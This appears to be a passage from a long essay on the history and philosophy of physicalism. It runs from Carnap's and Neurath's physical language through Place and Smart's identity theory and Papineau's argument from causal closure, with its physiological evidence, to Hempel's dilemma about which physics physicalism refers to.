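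Putnam thought the underlying mistake was to confuse causes with effects. Doctors once identified polio by its symptoms. After the discovery of the virus, they said that some patients who had shown every symptom had not had polio. The word had always referred to whatever normally caused the symptoms, so a statement about polio is not shorthand for a list of symptoms. He argued that pain is likewise the normal cause of wincing and crying out.

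The super-spartan objection is weaker against Carnap than against a philosopher who considers only outward behaviour. Crawford points out that Carnap wrote in 1938 that anger is not the same as an angry person's movements, which someone with strong self-control might suppress. Carnap and Hempel also included the nervous system in their translations. If super-spartans in pain have a distinctive brain state, a physiological sentence could still match the sentence about their pain. But Carnap did not have that physiological sentence, so he had to describe the bodily state mainly by the reactions it would produce, and those reactions depend on A's other mental states.

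Carnap gave up strict definitions partly for a reason of logic. In the logic he was using, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Suppose we define "A is excited" as "if someone questions A, then A answers vehemently". Then everyone whom nobody is questioning is excited, including people who are asleep. From 1936 he used what he called reduction sentences instead, for example:

- If someone questions A, then A is excited if and only if A answers vehemently.

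This sentence leaves open whether A is excited when nobody is asking questions, so it gives only a partial account of "excited" and cannot replace the word everywhere. It also still needs to exclude people who are excited but hide it well.

In a 1957 note, Carnap went further and compared the terms of scientific psychology with the theoretical terms of other sciences. A theory introduces such terms through its basic assumptions and connects some of them to observation. This approach suits belief and desire, because a psychologist can say how they work together without first defining either in terms of behaviour. Carnap still held that psychological statements are about a person's physical state, but he no longer required definitions that would eliminate the psychological terms.

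### A choice of language

In the 1950s Feigl argued that conscious experiences are identical with states of the brain. Carnap replied in 1963 that this was better understood as "a question concerning the choice of language" than as a question of fact. If researchers found that people are in a certain mental state exactly when their brains are in a certain physical state, Feigl would say there is one state with two names, and a dualist would say there are two states that always occur together. Both expect the same observations, so Carnap concluded that they were disagreeing about whether to describe people with one vocabulary or two. He preferred one and regarded Feigl's evidence as a reason for this preference.

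By 1950 Carnap had developed a general view of this kind. A linguistic framework is a vocabulary together with rules for using it and for testing statements made in it. Evidence can settle questions within a framework, such as whether Mr A is excited, but whether to adopt the framework is a practical decision, which people should make by considering how simple and useful it is. Carnap had been moving towards this view for some time. In 1932 he had called physicalism a "provable thesis", but the second part of *Testability and Meaning* (1936) has a section called "The Choice of a Psychological or a Physical Basis".

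This is an early form of the view that physicalism is a stance. On Carnap's later view, adopting the physical language is like Teller's policy of never wearing brown, which can be wise or unwise but not false. As with Tomas, though, the policy depends on some beliefs. Carnap said he believed there was good evidence that a single language would continue to work well. He also accepted that whether translation is possible is a matter of fact. If physiologists found two people in exactly the same bodily state, one angry and the other calm, no choice of language would make the physical description sufficient. Carnap could treat the dispute between Feigl and the dualist as a choice only because both accepted that the mental and physical states always occur together.

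### Neurath's universal slang

Neurath wanted something less exact. In 1919 he had run the Central Planning Office of a short-lived socialist republic in Bavaria, and he later helped develop Isotype, a system of pictures for presenting statistics to working-class audiences. Symons argues in *Neurath's Physicalism* that Neurath's physicalism had the same purpose. Neurath believed workers should decide together how to run the economy and what research to fund, so they needed a language for discussing these matters with scientists. He opposed metaphysics partly because he thought it supported nationalism and religion and divided workers.

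Neurath proposed to start with everyday language, remove words that came from magic, theology and metaphysics, and add technical terms where needed. He called the result a "universal slang". He said that people from different countries marooned on an island could soon talk to one another about fish, trees, pain and pleasure, and would have difficulty only with their gods and their metaphysics. He accepted that many words would remain vague. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), he compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea and can never take it apart in a dry dock.

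That paper was partly a criticism of Carnap, who had said that scientists do not need to verify their basic records of observation. Neurath imagined a scholar named Kalon who can write with both hands at once. He records with his left hand that he saw only a table in the room at 3:16, and with his right hand that he saw only a bird. Scientists cannot accept both records, so they must be free to reject a record of observation, just as they can reject a theory.

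Neurath also argued that people need a public language even to communicate with themselves. If Robinson Crusoe wants to compare today's notes with yesterday's, he has to understand them as Friday would. Ambrus reads this as an argument that a language only one person could understand is impossible. He finds that Carnap never accepted this argument. Carnap thought someone could have a private language for experiences, but that it would be useless to science.

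Ney observes that Carnap and Neurath both wavered over whether the common language should be that of physics or the everyday language for ordinary objects. According to Symons, Carnap hoped to reconstruct all of science in a single language, while Neurath mainly wanted researchers in different fields to understand one another and work together. The failure of translation was therefore less of a problem for Neurath. A sociologist can report that Otto was angry at a meeting on Tuesday, and others who were there can confirm or dispute this, even if nobody can define anger in physical terms.

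The disadvantage of Neurath's rule is that it excludes very little. A dualist who measures how people rate their pain can follow it, as long as she leaves immaterial souls out of her reports. The rule would be a very weak form of physicalism if it were a claim about the world, but Neurath intended it as a policy for cooperation and was open about the political values behind it. He kept calling himself a materialist in his political writing, despite Carnap's objections. Symons explains that for Neurath the word meant paying attention to people's material conditions and opposing what he regarded as bourgeois idealism.

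### How physicalism became a claim about the world

The rule against metaphysics did not last, and many later philosophers returned to the subject. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap had conceded that the Circle's original requirement of verifiability was too narrow, because it excluded some genuine scientific statements along with metaphysical ones, but he wanted only to modify it. Neurath died in 1945, and his socialist aims had little appeal for most philosophers in post-war America. Symons suggests that physicalism then acquired a different use. It gave philosophers a job close to science that physicists were not doing, which was to reconcile physics with ordinary beliefs about minds and values. This may explain why physicalism became popular, but it is not evidence that physicalism is true.

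The meaning of "physicalism" changed gradually. In 1957 Putnam still put "physicalism" in quotation marks and called it a working hypothesis, but the hypothesis was now that a subjective experience *is* a physical state of the organism, not a proposal about which language scientists should use. The identity theorists of the same period made similar claims about sensations and the brain.

After this change, physicalists kept the Vienna Circle's view that physics has a special place among the sciences, and they still wanted evidence that other people could check. But they could no longer dismiss dualism as meaningless, so they had to show that it was false or at least unlikely. Jaegwon Kim has objected that Carnap's translations cannot do this, because a lawful connection between pain and a brain state is compatible with several kinds of dualism. Crawford replies that the objection begs the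 question, since Carnap was not defending a metaphysical doctrine and did not need to rule dualism out. This is a good defence of Carnap, but it does not help later physicalists, who claim that there is only one state where the dualist sees two. Carnap had treated the choice between one state and two as a matter of convenience.

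## The scientific case for physicalism: brain processes, energy and causal closure

By the mid-1950s many philosophers had given up translating sentences about pain into sentences about behaviour, but some still thought that pain was physical. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), the British philosopher and psychologist U. T. Place accepted that believing and wanting are matters of how a person tends to behave, but he thought this approach failed for an "intractable residue" of pains, mental images and the ways things look and sound. These seem to be processes inside the person, and Place argued that they could be processes in the brain. He called this "a reasonable scientific hypothesis", a description that van Fraassen later rejected for materialism as a whole. J. J. C. Smart, Place's former colleague in Adelaide, defended the same view against a list of objections in *Sensations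 and brain processes* (1959).

### Lightning and the electric discharge

Place began by distinguishing two uses of "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, so anyone who understands the words knows that it is true. To find out whether "His table is an old packing case" is true, someone has to look at the table. It is no contradiction to say that a man has a table but no packing case, even though this man's table is one. Philosophers had argued that pain cannot be a brain process because it is no contradiction to say that someone is in pain while nothing is happening in their skull. Place replied that the same reasoning would prove that the table is not a packing case.

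A person can see at a glance that the table is a packing case, but nobody will find nerve impulses by paying closer attention to a pain. Place therefore needed an example of one event that people observe in two very different ways, and he chose lightning. Someone watching a flash, however closely, never sees electric charges, which physicists detect by other means. Yet the flash and the motion of electric charges are the same event.

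Correlation alone does not show that experiences are brain processes. The tides vary with the phases of the moon, but someone observing the tides is not observing the moon. Place suggested that we treat scientific and everyday observations as observations of the same event when the scientific ones, together with a theory, directly explain the everyday ones. We identify lightning with an electrical discharge, for example, because a discharge through the air produces the kind of light that leads people to report a flash. By this standard, scientists could establish that experiences are brain processes if they used those processes to explain people's reports of their experiences.

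The physiologist Charles Sherrington had doubted that brain processes could explain conscious experience. He could trace the causes from sunlight entering the eye to an electrical disturbance in the brain, but the person then sees a bright disc in the sky, and there is no disc in the brain. Place replied that Sherrington had committed the "phenomenological fallacy" of supposing that people who describe their experiences are describing objects on an internal cinema screen. When someone reports a green after-image, there is nothing green in her brain and probably nothing green in front of her. Place thought she was saying only that she was having the sort of experience she normally has when she looks at a patch of green light. To explain her report, a physiologist has to show that her brain is doing the sort of thing it normally does when she looks at such a patch.

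Smart proposed that someone who says "I see a yellowish-orange after-image" means roughly that something is going on like what goes on when she is awake, her eyes are open, and there is an orange in front of her in good light. He called this wording "topic-neutral" because it leaves open whether what is going on is in a brain or a soul. An ancient Greek who thought the brain was an organ for cooling the body could truthfully make the same report. Similarly, a person who has never heard of doctors can truthfully say "someone is in the room" when the doctor is there, even though the "someone" and the doctor are the same person.

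Smart needed this account to answer an objection from the philosopher Max Black. People recognise Venus by one set of properties in the evening and by another in the morning. If an experience is a brain process, people must likewise recognise it by some property when they have it. The obvious candidate is a felt quality, such as its yellowness, which no physiologist would include in a description of the process. Physical brain processes would then have some non-physical properties. On Smart's account, people notice only that one experience is like another, without knowing in what respect. He was not sure this was possible, and said he was less confident of having met this objection than any of the others.

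### No experiment could decide

Place and Smart both said that the identity between experiences and brain processes just happens to hold, a claim that Saul Kripke later used against them. Place thought the identity was a scientific hypothesis, and Smart only partly agreed. Scientists can find out whether sensations are processes in the brain, the heart or the liver, and they have found overwhelming evidence for the brain. But a dualist can accept that evidence. Epiphenomenalists, for example, are dualists who hold that brain processes cause experiences and that experiences cause nothing. They expect exactly the same recordings, behaviour and reports as Smart, and they also explain every report by processes in the brain, so their view passes Place's test as well as Smart's does. Smart concluded that no conceivable experiment could decide between the two views.

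He compared the choice to one from the nineteenth century. The English naturalist Philip Gosse had proposed that God created the Earth about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks and the cliffs already eroded. No scientist would take this seriously, even though no evidence can count against it, because it leaves millions of facts unexplained. For example, scientists could no longer explain the shape of pterodactyl bones by the animals' evolution from earlier ones. Smart thought that dualism had the same fault, because it requires a large number of basic laws, each linking some brain process to some experience, that people would just have to accept. These would also be unlike any other basic laws, since those of physics are about simple things such as particles, while a law about pain would have to mention an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons. Smart called experiences attached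 to the world in this way "nomological danglers", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Herbert Feigl for things that hang from the rest of nature by a law of their own.

The comparison with Gosse is unfair in one respect, because Gosse gave up explanations that geologists already had, whereas the epiphenomenalist keeps every explanation in physics and physiology and adds some laws. Smart's view still has an advantage, since the dualist must accept without explanation that a certain brain process goes with pain rather than an itch. If the pain *is* the process, there are not two things to connect. Smart illustrated this with the burglar Bill Sikes, who can be correlated with his footprints but not with himself.

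How much this advantage matters depends on why people prefer simple theories. Simplicity is a reason to believe that experiences are brain processes if simpler theories are more likely to be true, but only a reason to adopt physicalism as a policy if they are just easier to work with. Carnap had already preferred one vocabulary to two for roughly the second reason. Smart clearly meant simplicity as a reason for belief. Unlike Carnap, he said that the dualist's hypothesis was perfectly intelligible, and he thought it was false.

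He also admitted that his conviction went beyond his arguments. He found it "frankly unbelievable" that physics should explain everything except sensations, and called this part of his paper "largely a confession of faith". Still, he gave a reason for that faith: scientists were increasingly able to treat living things, including people, as physical and chemical mechanisms.

### Why physicalism spread when it did

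Smart's reason is central to David Papineau's account of the history. In *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001), Papineau set out to explain why so many philosophers after 1950 adopted physicalism as a doctrine about what things consist of. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), he argues that they were responding to changes in what scientists thought could move matter, not simply deciding to adopt it, as some people suspect.

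René Descartes held that the universe contains a fixed amount of motion, which he calculated by multiplying each body's mass by its speed. This product does not depend on direction, so a mind could steer particles in the brain without changing the total, just as a car can round a bend at a steady speed. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, explains how Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz ruled this out. Leibniz replaced Descartes's rule with the conservation of momentum, which does depend on direction, and of kinetic energy. In his physics, particles affect one another only by colliding, and these two laws determine how they move afterwards, so a mind cannot change their motion. Leibniz thought God had arranged for minds and bodies to keep in step without affecting each other, rather than concluding that the mind is physical.

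Newton's physics again allowed for mental forces, because it did not limit the kinds of force that could exist. His followers accepted magnetic, chemical and cohesive forces, and also vital and mental forces found only in living and thinking things. For more than a century a dualist could hold, without contradicting physics, that the mind moves the body. In the mid-nineteenth century the conservation of energy restricted what such forces could do, and in the twentieth century physiologists stopped believing in them. Papineau told the interview site 3:16 AM that mainstream scientists still accepted vital and mental powers a century ago. Once scientists had rejected them, Feigl, Smart, Putnam, Lewis and Donald Davidson quickly concluded that the mind is physical.

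The timing fits Papineau's account, and Smart's own explanation of his faith supports it. The Brains Blog's *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* praises the 2001 paper but notes that its history is quick and in places openly speculative. Lange is a difficult case for that history, since he accepted in the 1870s that only physical causes move the brain's atoms and still rejected materialism as a philosophy. Leibniz had combined a similar view of matter with dualism. Scientific opinion about the causes of movement can therefore explain only part of physicalism's rise. Philosophers also had to give up the Vienna Circle's rejection of metaphysics and Lange's view that we know only appearances.

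### Energy in living bodies

Helmholtz's 1847 treatise gave the conservation of energy its first fully general mathematical form. The kinetic energy of a system's moving parts plus its potential energy, such as the energy stored in a lifted weight or a stretched spring, stays constant as long as nothing enters or leaves the system. Tiehen's *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* describes how Helmholtz used this principle to argue against a special force of life. If such a force could switch off a body's weight for a moment, an animal could raise a one-kilogram stone ten metres without effort, restore its weight and let it fall. The falling stone would deliver about 98 joules (its mass times the strength of gravity times the height), and the animal could repeat the process forever. Helmholtz rejected any force that could do this because he held that perpetual motion was impossible.

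His argument excludes forces that come and go freely, but not every mental force. Gravity takes kinetic energy from a rising stone and gives it back when the stone falls. A mental force could do the same in the brain if it obeyed a strict law. Some nineteenth-century scientists believed in such a force. According to *Philosophy of the Social Sciences* (2009), "nervous energy" originally meant the potential energy of a field of nervous force.

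Physiologists also had to test whether living bodies conserve energy. In the 1820s the French physicist César Despretz compared the heat an animal gave off with the heat its body should have produced by burning carbon and hydrogen. The calculated heat was 74 to 90 per cent of what he measured. *The Elements Of The Science Of Nutrition* attributes the gap to his method, though Despretz thought that food, friction and the movement of the blood made up the difference. In the early 1890s the German physiologist Max Rubner kept dogs in a better calorimeter, a chamber for measuring heat, and found that the calculated and measured heat agreed to within about one per cent.

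Atwater and Rosa, in *A New Respiration Calorimeter and Experiments on the Conservation of Energy*, reported one of the first good measurements on a human being. In January 1898, after four days on a set diet, a man spent four more days on the same diet in a sealed chamber at Wesleyan University in Connecticut. He mostly read and slept, and ate weighed portions of beef, bread, milk, cereal and ginger snaps. Water in pipes carried away his heat, and the instruments were so sensitive that the observers could tell when he turned over in bed.

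His food contained 2,717 kilocalories a day. Atwater and Rosa subtracted 142 for faeces, 149 for urine and 171 for fat that his body had stored, then added 20 for protein that it had broken down. They therefore expected 2,275 kilocalories of heat, and measured 2,310, which is 1.5 per cent more. In an earlier experiment, in which the subject pedalled a stationary bicycle attached to a dynamo, the measured energy fell short, at 3,726 kilocalories a day where they expected 3,830. They wrote that it would "perhaps be unwarranted" to say they had completely demonstrated that the law holds in the human body, but that they were reasonably close.

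Wilbur Atwater continued the work with the chemist Francis Benedict. Katch, in *Francis Gano Benedict (1870-1957)*, counts more than 500 experiments on rest, exercise and diet over twelve years. One set of results appears in *The science of life*, a popular survey of biology. Over nineteen 24-hour periods, a man gave out an average of 2,682 calories a day and ate food that would yield 2,688 if burnt, a difference of less than 0.25 per cent.

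These are good reasons to think that bodies conserve energy, but they are weak evidence about whether minds move bodies. The discrepancy of 35 calories a day in the first experiment is equivalent to about 1.7 watts of continuous power, and a whole human brain uses only about 20 watts. Even 6 calories a day is roughly 0.3 watts. Starting an impulse in a nerve cell takes far less than a billionth of a joule, so a mind could start an enormous number of them every second without any calorimeter detecting it. A mental force that returned any energy it took would not change the totals.

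### Nerve impulses and the decline of vitalism

Investigators looking for such a force had to examine the nerves themselves. Helmholtz's teacher Johannes Müller had thought that nobody would ever measure the speed of a nerve impulse. In 1850 Helmholtz measured it in frogs and found that it was slower than sound, at around 30 metres a second. About a century later, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, a grandson of Thomas Henry Huxley, explained how the impulse travels. They worked with a nerve fibre from the squid that is wide enough to hold an electrode, and described the electric current *I* through a patch of its membrane with this equation:

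I = C·dV/dt + g_Na(V − V_Na) + g_K(V − V_K) + g_L(V − V_L)

*V* is the voltage across the membrane and *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are the currents of sodium, potassium, and everything else that leaks through. Each *g* measures how easily a current flows, and each current stops when the voltage reaches a particular value, such as V_Na for sodium. Hodgkin and Huxley held the voltage at one level after another and measured how the sodium and potassium currents responded. In 1952, they used these measurements to calculate the shape and speed of an impulse. They predicted a speed of 18.8 metres a second, and the measured speed was 21.2. They needed no term for anything except ordinary electrical and chemical processes.

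This was strong evidence about isolated nerve fibres, but it did not show what happens in the brain when a person makes a decision. John Eccles, who shared the 1963 Nobel Prize with Hodgkin and Huxley for his work on the junctions between nerve cells, knew the evidence well and remained a dualist. He later proposed that the mind acts at those junctions by changing the probability that one cell releases a chemical signal to the next.

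Biologists had been arguing in a similar way about vitalism, the belief, rejected by Thomas Henry Huxley, that life has a special ingredient. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo and found that each grew into a complete, smaller larva instead of half of one. Driesch reasoned that no machine could do this if cut in two, and he came to believe that a non-physical agent, which he called an entelechy, directed the growth. The Vienna Circle rejected entelechies because vitalists offered no testable laws about them.

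Vitalism declined mainly because biologists kept finding chemical explanations for processes that had seemed to need something more. In 1897 Eduard Buchner showed that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without any living cells. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick described a structure for DNA that suggested how living things copy their hereditary material. Biologists also learned that each of Driesch's two cells carries a full set of genes, and that embryonic cells adjust their growth in response to chemical signals from one another. Papineau thinks this research on cells did more than physics to persuade scientists that bodily events have only physical causes.

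He infers that if special forces were at work in living bodies, a hundred years of close examination should have revealed some sign of them. This argument is very strong for digestion, muscle contraction and the conduction of impulses, but weaker for the activity of a whole human brain, which nobody has followed cell by cell while a person makes a decision. Hendry (1999), in *Molecular Models and the Question of Physicalism*, complains that physicalists call their claim about causes empirical but rarely set out the evidence in detail. He argues that even models of molecules do not support the claim. Chemists usually fix the positions of the atomic nuclei before they calculate what the electrons do, so a successful calculation does not show that the molecule's shape follows from physics alone. A physicalist can reply that chemists simplify in this way because the full calculation is too hard,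 and that no measurement has suggested that anything non-physical holds the nuclei in place.

### The argument from causal closure

Papineau and many others use this evidence to support causal closure, the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. "Sufficient" means that the physical cause needs no non-physical help. Papineau adds that the cause must be "immediate", so that it does not work by way of something non-physical. Closure is compatible with the existence of non-physical things, such as ghosts who never affect anything in our world. To reach a conclusion about minds, Papineau adds two more premises to closure. Tiehen sets out all three, and the table applies them to Rosa, who is thirsty and reaches for a glass of water.

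| Claim | In Rosa's case | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical events have sufficient physical causes. | Activity in her brain and nerves is enough to move her arm. | A generalisation from findings in physiology and physics |
| Mental events have physical effects. | Her thirst makes her arm move. | Everyday experience |
| These effects do not always have two separate sufficient causes. | Her arm does not move once because of her nerves and again because of her thirst. | A principle about explanation |
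| So mental events are physical events. | Her thirst is activity in her brain. | Follows from the other three |

A physiologist could trace the movement backwards. The muscle fibres in Rosa's arm contract because nerve endings release a chemical onto them. The nerve endings do this because impulses arrive from the spinal cord, and those impulses depend on activity in the motor cortex. That activity depends on earlier activity elsewhere in the brain, including in cells that respond when the blood becomes too salty. If closure is true, every step in this sequence has a sufficient physical cause. But Rosa also reached for the glass because she was thirsty. If her thirst is not part of the physical sequence, it is a second cause of a movement that would have happened anyway.

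No experiment has established closure directly. Physiologists have traced many sequences of this kind in part and none completely, and closure extends their findings to every physical event. Evidence could still refute it. Suppose physics gave a junction in Rosa's brain a 30 per cent chance of releasing its chemical signal, but the junction released it 50 per cent of the time when she decided to move. If no physical difference explained the increase, closure would be false and Eccles would have been right. Quantum mechanics does not help Eccles. On many interpretations some physical events are a matter of chance, but Papineau points out that earlier physical circumstances still fix the chances. A decision that changed those chances would therefore violate closure, as would a decision that pushed an atom.

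No physiologist could test the principle that Rosa's arm movement does not have two separate causes, however, because the movement would be the same either way. Like Smart's case against dualism, the principle depends on a preference for explanations without unnecessary parts. Hardly anyone doubts in ordinary life that thirst moves people to drink, but this belief is neither a laboratory finding nor a principle of method, and some philosophers have given it up to avoid the conclusion.

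The argument applies only to things that have physical effects. If numbers and moral values have none, it gives no reason to think they are physical. Philosophers have also applied causal closure to other subjects. For example, Montero, in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, mentions arguments against a non-physical God who acts on the world.

### Does the conservation of energy imply closure?

Many physicalists have argued from the conservation of energy alone. A soul has no mass, charge or position, so it seems to have no energy to give to a brain cell. Lewis wrote that if something non-physical made a difference to the motion of particles, physics would be "Not just silent, not just incomplete", but wrong. But Papineau rejects the argument from conservation, because a mental force that stored and returned energy would break no conservation law. He relies instead on physiologists' failure to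 find such a force.

Tiehen argues that no collection of facts from physics could entail causal closure. Suppose a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy plane that was about to destroy a bomber, and the bomber then destroys its target. The pilot helped to cause the target's destruction without firing at it or passing any energy to it. Now suppose a billiard ball is rolling towards a pocket in a world with two non-physical substances. One is about to stop the ball, but the other prevents this. The ball rolls exactly as physicists would predict, and energy is conserved. But the ball would not have reached the pocket without the second substance, so a physical event has a non-physical cause. Closure is therefore false in a world that matches ours in every physical detail.

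Some dualists defend a serious version of this idea. Gibb proposes that mental events are "double preventers", which do not cause physical events but enable physical causes to produce them. On this view, Rosa's thirst would prevent something that would otherwise have kept her arm still. A physicalist can grant that this is possible and ask for evidence that anything non-physical was about to hold her arm back. There could hardly be any, because Gibb's theory predicts the same movements that physicists and physiologists expect. Gosse's theory of the fossils is consistent with every observation for the same reason, and the physicalist can object to Gibb's theory as Smart objected to Gosse's.

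Emergentists raise a different difficulty, because they hold that a sufficiently complex brain acquires new properties that act on its parts. In *Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics*, Yates argues that the usual statements of closure do not exclude this. Rosa's physical state might be sufficient for her arm to move only because it always produces such a property, which then helps move the arm. Papineau's word "immediate" is meant to rule this out, but it also makes closure harder to support. Evidence that a certain brain state always leads to a certain movement is no longer enough, because an emergentist would expect it too. Physicalists need evidence that neurons inside a thinking brain obey the same laws as neurons on a laboratory bench.

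### Does physics describe causes at all?

In 1912 Bertrand Russell argued that advanced physics has no use for the idea of a cause. Physicists use equations such as *f = ma* to relate force, mass and acceleration, but nothing in the equation shows that the force causes the acceleration rather than the reverse. If Russell was right, physicists could not have discovered causal closure, the principle that every physical event has a physical cause. Melnyk, in *From Materialism to Physicalism*, takes Russell's view seriously but notes that there might still be causes at other levels, such as the level of nerves and muscles. Most of the evidence for closure comes from physiologists, who do talk about causes.

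Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, use Russell's point to separate closure from physical determinism, the claim that earlier physical states and the laws of physics fix all later physical states. They accept determinism but argue that closure is a claim in a different language, which they call the Causal Stance. They use "stance" to mean a way of describing things, not in van Fraassen's sense. In this language, one thing causes another if someone could change the second by changing the first, but not the other way round. Warming a room raises the reading on a thermometer, but altering the reading does not warm the room. The laws of physics alone do not always distinguish cause from effect in this way.

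They then describe a system that is deterministic but not causally closed, with a lower level of physical states and an upper level that depends on them. Equations at the upper level set a goal, and a feedback mechanism changes the lower-level states until they satisfy it. An example might be Rosa's brain correcting the path of her hand until it reaches the glass. Changing the goal would change the movement, so in causal language the goal is a cause of what the physical parts do, even though in the language of physics each physical state still follows from earlier ones.

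This is a reasonable way to defend the idea that goals and desires cause things, and it shows that physicalists should not equate determinism with closure. But it doesn't support dualism. The goals in the model depend wholly on physical states, and Ohmura and Kuniyoshi call their position materialist. A physicalist can also restate the argument without mentioning physical causes. Gabbani (2013) quotes an earlier formulation by Papineau in which prior physical events determine every physical event, or its chances, according to physical laws. If Rosa's earlier physical state already fixes the chance that her arm will move, a non-physical thirst cannot raise or lower that chance.

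### Two causes or none

Someone could accept closure and still say that Rosa's arm moves because of two separate causes, her thirst and her brain activity. Events do sometimes have two sufficient causes, as in Papineau's example of a man who is shot and struck by lightning at the same moment. But that is a coincidence, whereas Rosa's thirst and her brain activity would have to occur together every time she drank. Papineau says this would require a mechanism to keep them together and that there is no plausible candidate.

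A dualist can say that the thirst and the brain process occur together because it is a law of nature that this kind of process produces thirst. Smart found such laws too odd to believe, so the objection to double causes partly depends on his argument from simplicity. The dualist also has to admit that the thirst is redundant, since on this view the brain process would have moved Rosa's arm by itself.

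Many physicalists accept that the thirst and the brain process both cause the movement, but deny that the two are independent. They think that thirst, like the octopus's pain, depends wholly on the creature's physical state without being identical with any one type of brain process. Nobody would then have to explain separately why the thirst and the brain process occur together. Jaegwon Kim objected that the thirst would still contribute nothing to causing the movement. One reply uses the example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson tile, we would naturally say that it does so because the tile is red, not because it is crimson, since any other red would have had the same effect. Similarly, if Rosa would have reached for the glass with slightly different neurons firing, as long as she was thirsty, then her thirst may explain the movement better than the exact pattern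 of firing does.

The remaining way to avoid the physicalist conclusion is to deny that experience has any physical effects. Frank Jackson in 1982 and David Chalmers in 1996 argued for this view, called epiphenomenalism. It is compatible with Papineau's definition of closure but not with Kim's. According to Gabbani, Kim held that tracing a physical event's causes or *effects* never leads outside the physical domain. This rules out non-physical experiences produced by the brain, but the physiological evidence does not support so strong a claim, because physiologists looked for unexplained bodily movements and would not have detected an experience that causes no movement.

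Epiphenomenalism is also hard to believe because it implies that the feeling of thirst has no part in making Rosa drink or say "I'm thirsty". She would have said the same words without feeling anything. Epiphenomenalists reply that her report can still be reliable, because the brain process that makes her say it also produces the feeling. Similarly, a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm without causing it, because low pressure causes both. But people know that barometers are reliable because they have also seen the storms, and nobody except Rosa can check whether the feeling is there. Even her own confidence that she feels thirsty, as far as it depends on her brain, would have been the same without the feeling.

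## Hempel's dilemma: which physics does physicalism refer to?

The argument from causal closure uses the word "physical" in its premises and conclusion without defining it. Physicalists often define physical things as whatever physicists describe. Carl Hempel, who in 1935 had tried to put "Paul has a toothache" into physical terms, later saw a problem with this definition. Physicists keep changing their theories, so anyone who says that everything is physical has to say which physics they mean.

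### Two bad options

Hempel raised the problem in a 1969 essay on reduction and again in a 1980 commentary on the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Stoljar's *Hempel's Dilemma* quotes the later passage, where Hempel questioned the Vienna Circle's hope that all of science could use the language of physics. He asked, "The language of what physics is meant?" He ruled out the language of eighteenth-century physics because it included "caloric fluid", a substance that supposedly carried heat and does not exist. He also ruled out the language of contemporary physics because it would change too. A language for the true theory of all physical phenomena might do, but Hempel thought it quite unclear what "physical phenomenon" meant.

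In 1990 the philosophers Tim Crane and Hugh Mellor applied the problem to claims about what exists. They considered the proposal that a science is physical if it is reducible in principle to physics. If "physics" means present physics, nothing that physicists add later will be physical, which implies that physics is already complete, and nobody believes that. If it means future physics, the definition is circular, because we would have to know which sciences are physical before we could say what that physics must cover. Crane and Mellor traced the difficulty to seventeenth-century materialists, who told physicists what matter had to be like. After physicists found it to be different in almost every respect, materialists "lost their metaphysical nerve" and agreed to accept whatever physicists discovered.

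Stoljar sets out the dilemma as three premises:

- If physical properties are by definition those in current physics, physicalism is false.
- If physical properties are by definition those in an ideal, finished physics, we do not know what physicalism says.
- Physical properties are by definition one or the other.

Physicalism is therefore either false or a claim whose content we do not know. If we do not know its content, nobody can have evidence for it or believe it with the 0.9 confidence that Rosa has in physicalism.

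### The mass of the neutrino

The Standard Model is physicists' theory of the known particles and every force between them except gravity. By the mid-1990s it had survived more than twenty years of experiments. In it, neutrinos, uncharged particles that pass through almost everything, have no mass. But detectors on Earth were finding fewer neutrinos than expected, with up to two thirds missing, according to the Nobel Prize press release on the 2015 physics award. Experiments led by Takaaki Kajita in Japan and Arthur McDonald in Canada explained the shortage by showing that neutrinos change from one kind into another as they travel, so detectors for one kind had missed the others. The Kavli Foundation's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2015* dates Kajita's discovery to 1998.

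Neutrinos could not do this if they all had no mass. In the simplest case, with only two kinds, the chance that a neutrino has changed after travelling a distance *L* with energy *E* is:

P = sin²(2θ) · sin²(1.27 Δm² L/E)

Here θ measures how strongly the two kinds mix, and Δm² is the difference between the squares of the two masses. The number 1.27 comes from the choice of units. If both masses are zero, Δm² is zero, and so is the chance of a change. The Standard Model of the time was therefore wrong about neutrinos.

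Ney's *Physicalism, Not Scientism* uses this case to argue against defining physicalism by current physics. If a philosopher had said in 1995 that physicalism is the view that the world is fundamentally as the Standard Model and general relativity describe it, Kajita and McDonald's experiments would have refuted physicalism as she defined it. But nobody treated the discovery as evidence for dualism, and physicalists went on believing what they had believed before, so their view must have been different from the one she described.

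A more careful philosopher could have avoided this refutation by claiming only that every basic property is one found in the Standard Model, such as mass, charge or spin. Neutrino mass doesn't refute that claim, because electrons already had mass. But the list of properties is probably incomplete. Ney points out that dark matter and dark energy make up an estimated 27 and 68 per cent of the universe, and that physicists have almost no idea what they are. If dark matter has a basic property that no known particle has, the more careful claim is false too, though that wouldn't support dualism either.

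### A physics with tastes and smells in it

Perhaps physicalism should refer to completed physics. Stoljar imagines that physics is finished in 3027 and that the final theory mentions the properties F, G and H. Physicalism is then the claim that everything depends on F, G and H. We can refer to these properties but have no idea what they are, just as someone can talk about the inventor of the zip without knowing who that was.

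A finished physics might also include things that physicalists deny. Suppose dualists are right that no description of matter, charge and gravity could account for the taste of strawberries. Physicists are supposed to describe the basic features of everything, so they would have to add tastes, smells and bodily sensations to their theory as basic features. As Ney observes, the world would then be as the finished physics describes it, and physicalism would be true by this definition even though the dualists were right.

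Ney also objects that physics may never be finished, since physicists could run out of money, ability or time. A physicalist can answer this by referring to the theory that would be true and complete, whether or not anyone ever finds it. But the physicalist still would not know what that theory contained, and it might include tastes.

### Keeping to current physics

Andrew Melnyk defends a physicalism based on current physics. He concedes that past theories of physics usually turned out to be false and incomplete, and that today's very likely are too. But he thinks people may accept a hypothesis if it is more likely than its rivals, and he does not count a theory that nobody has formulated yet as a rival.

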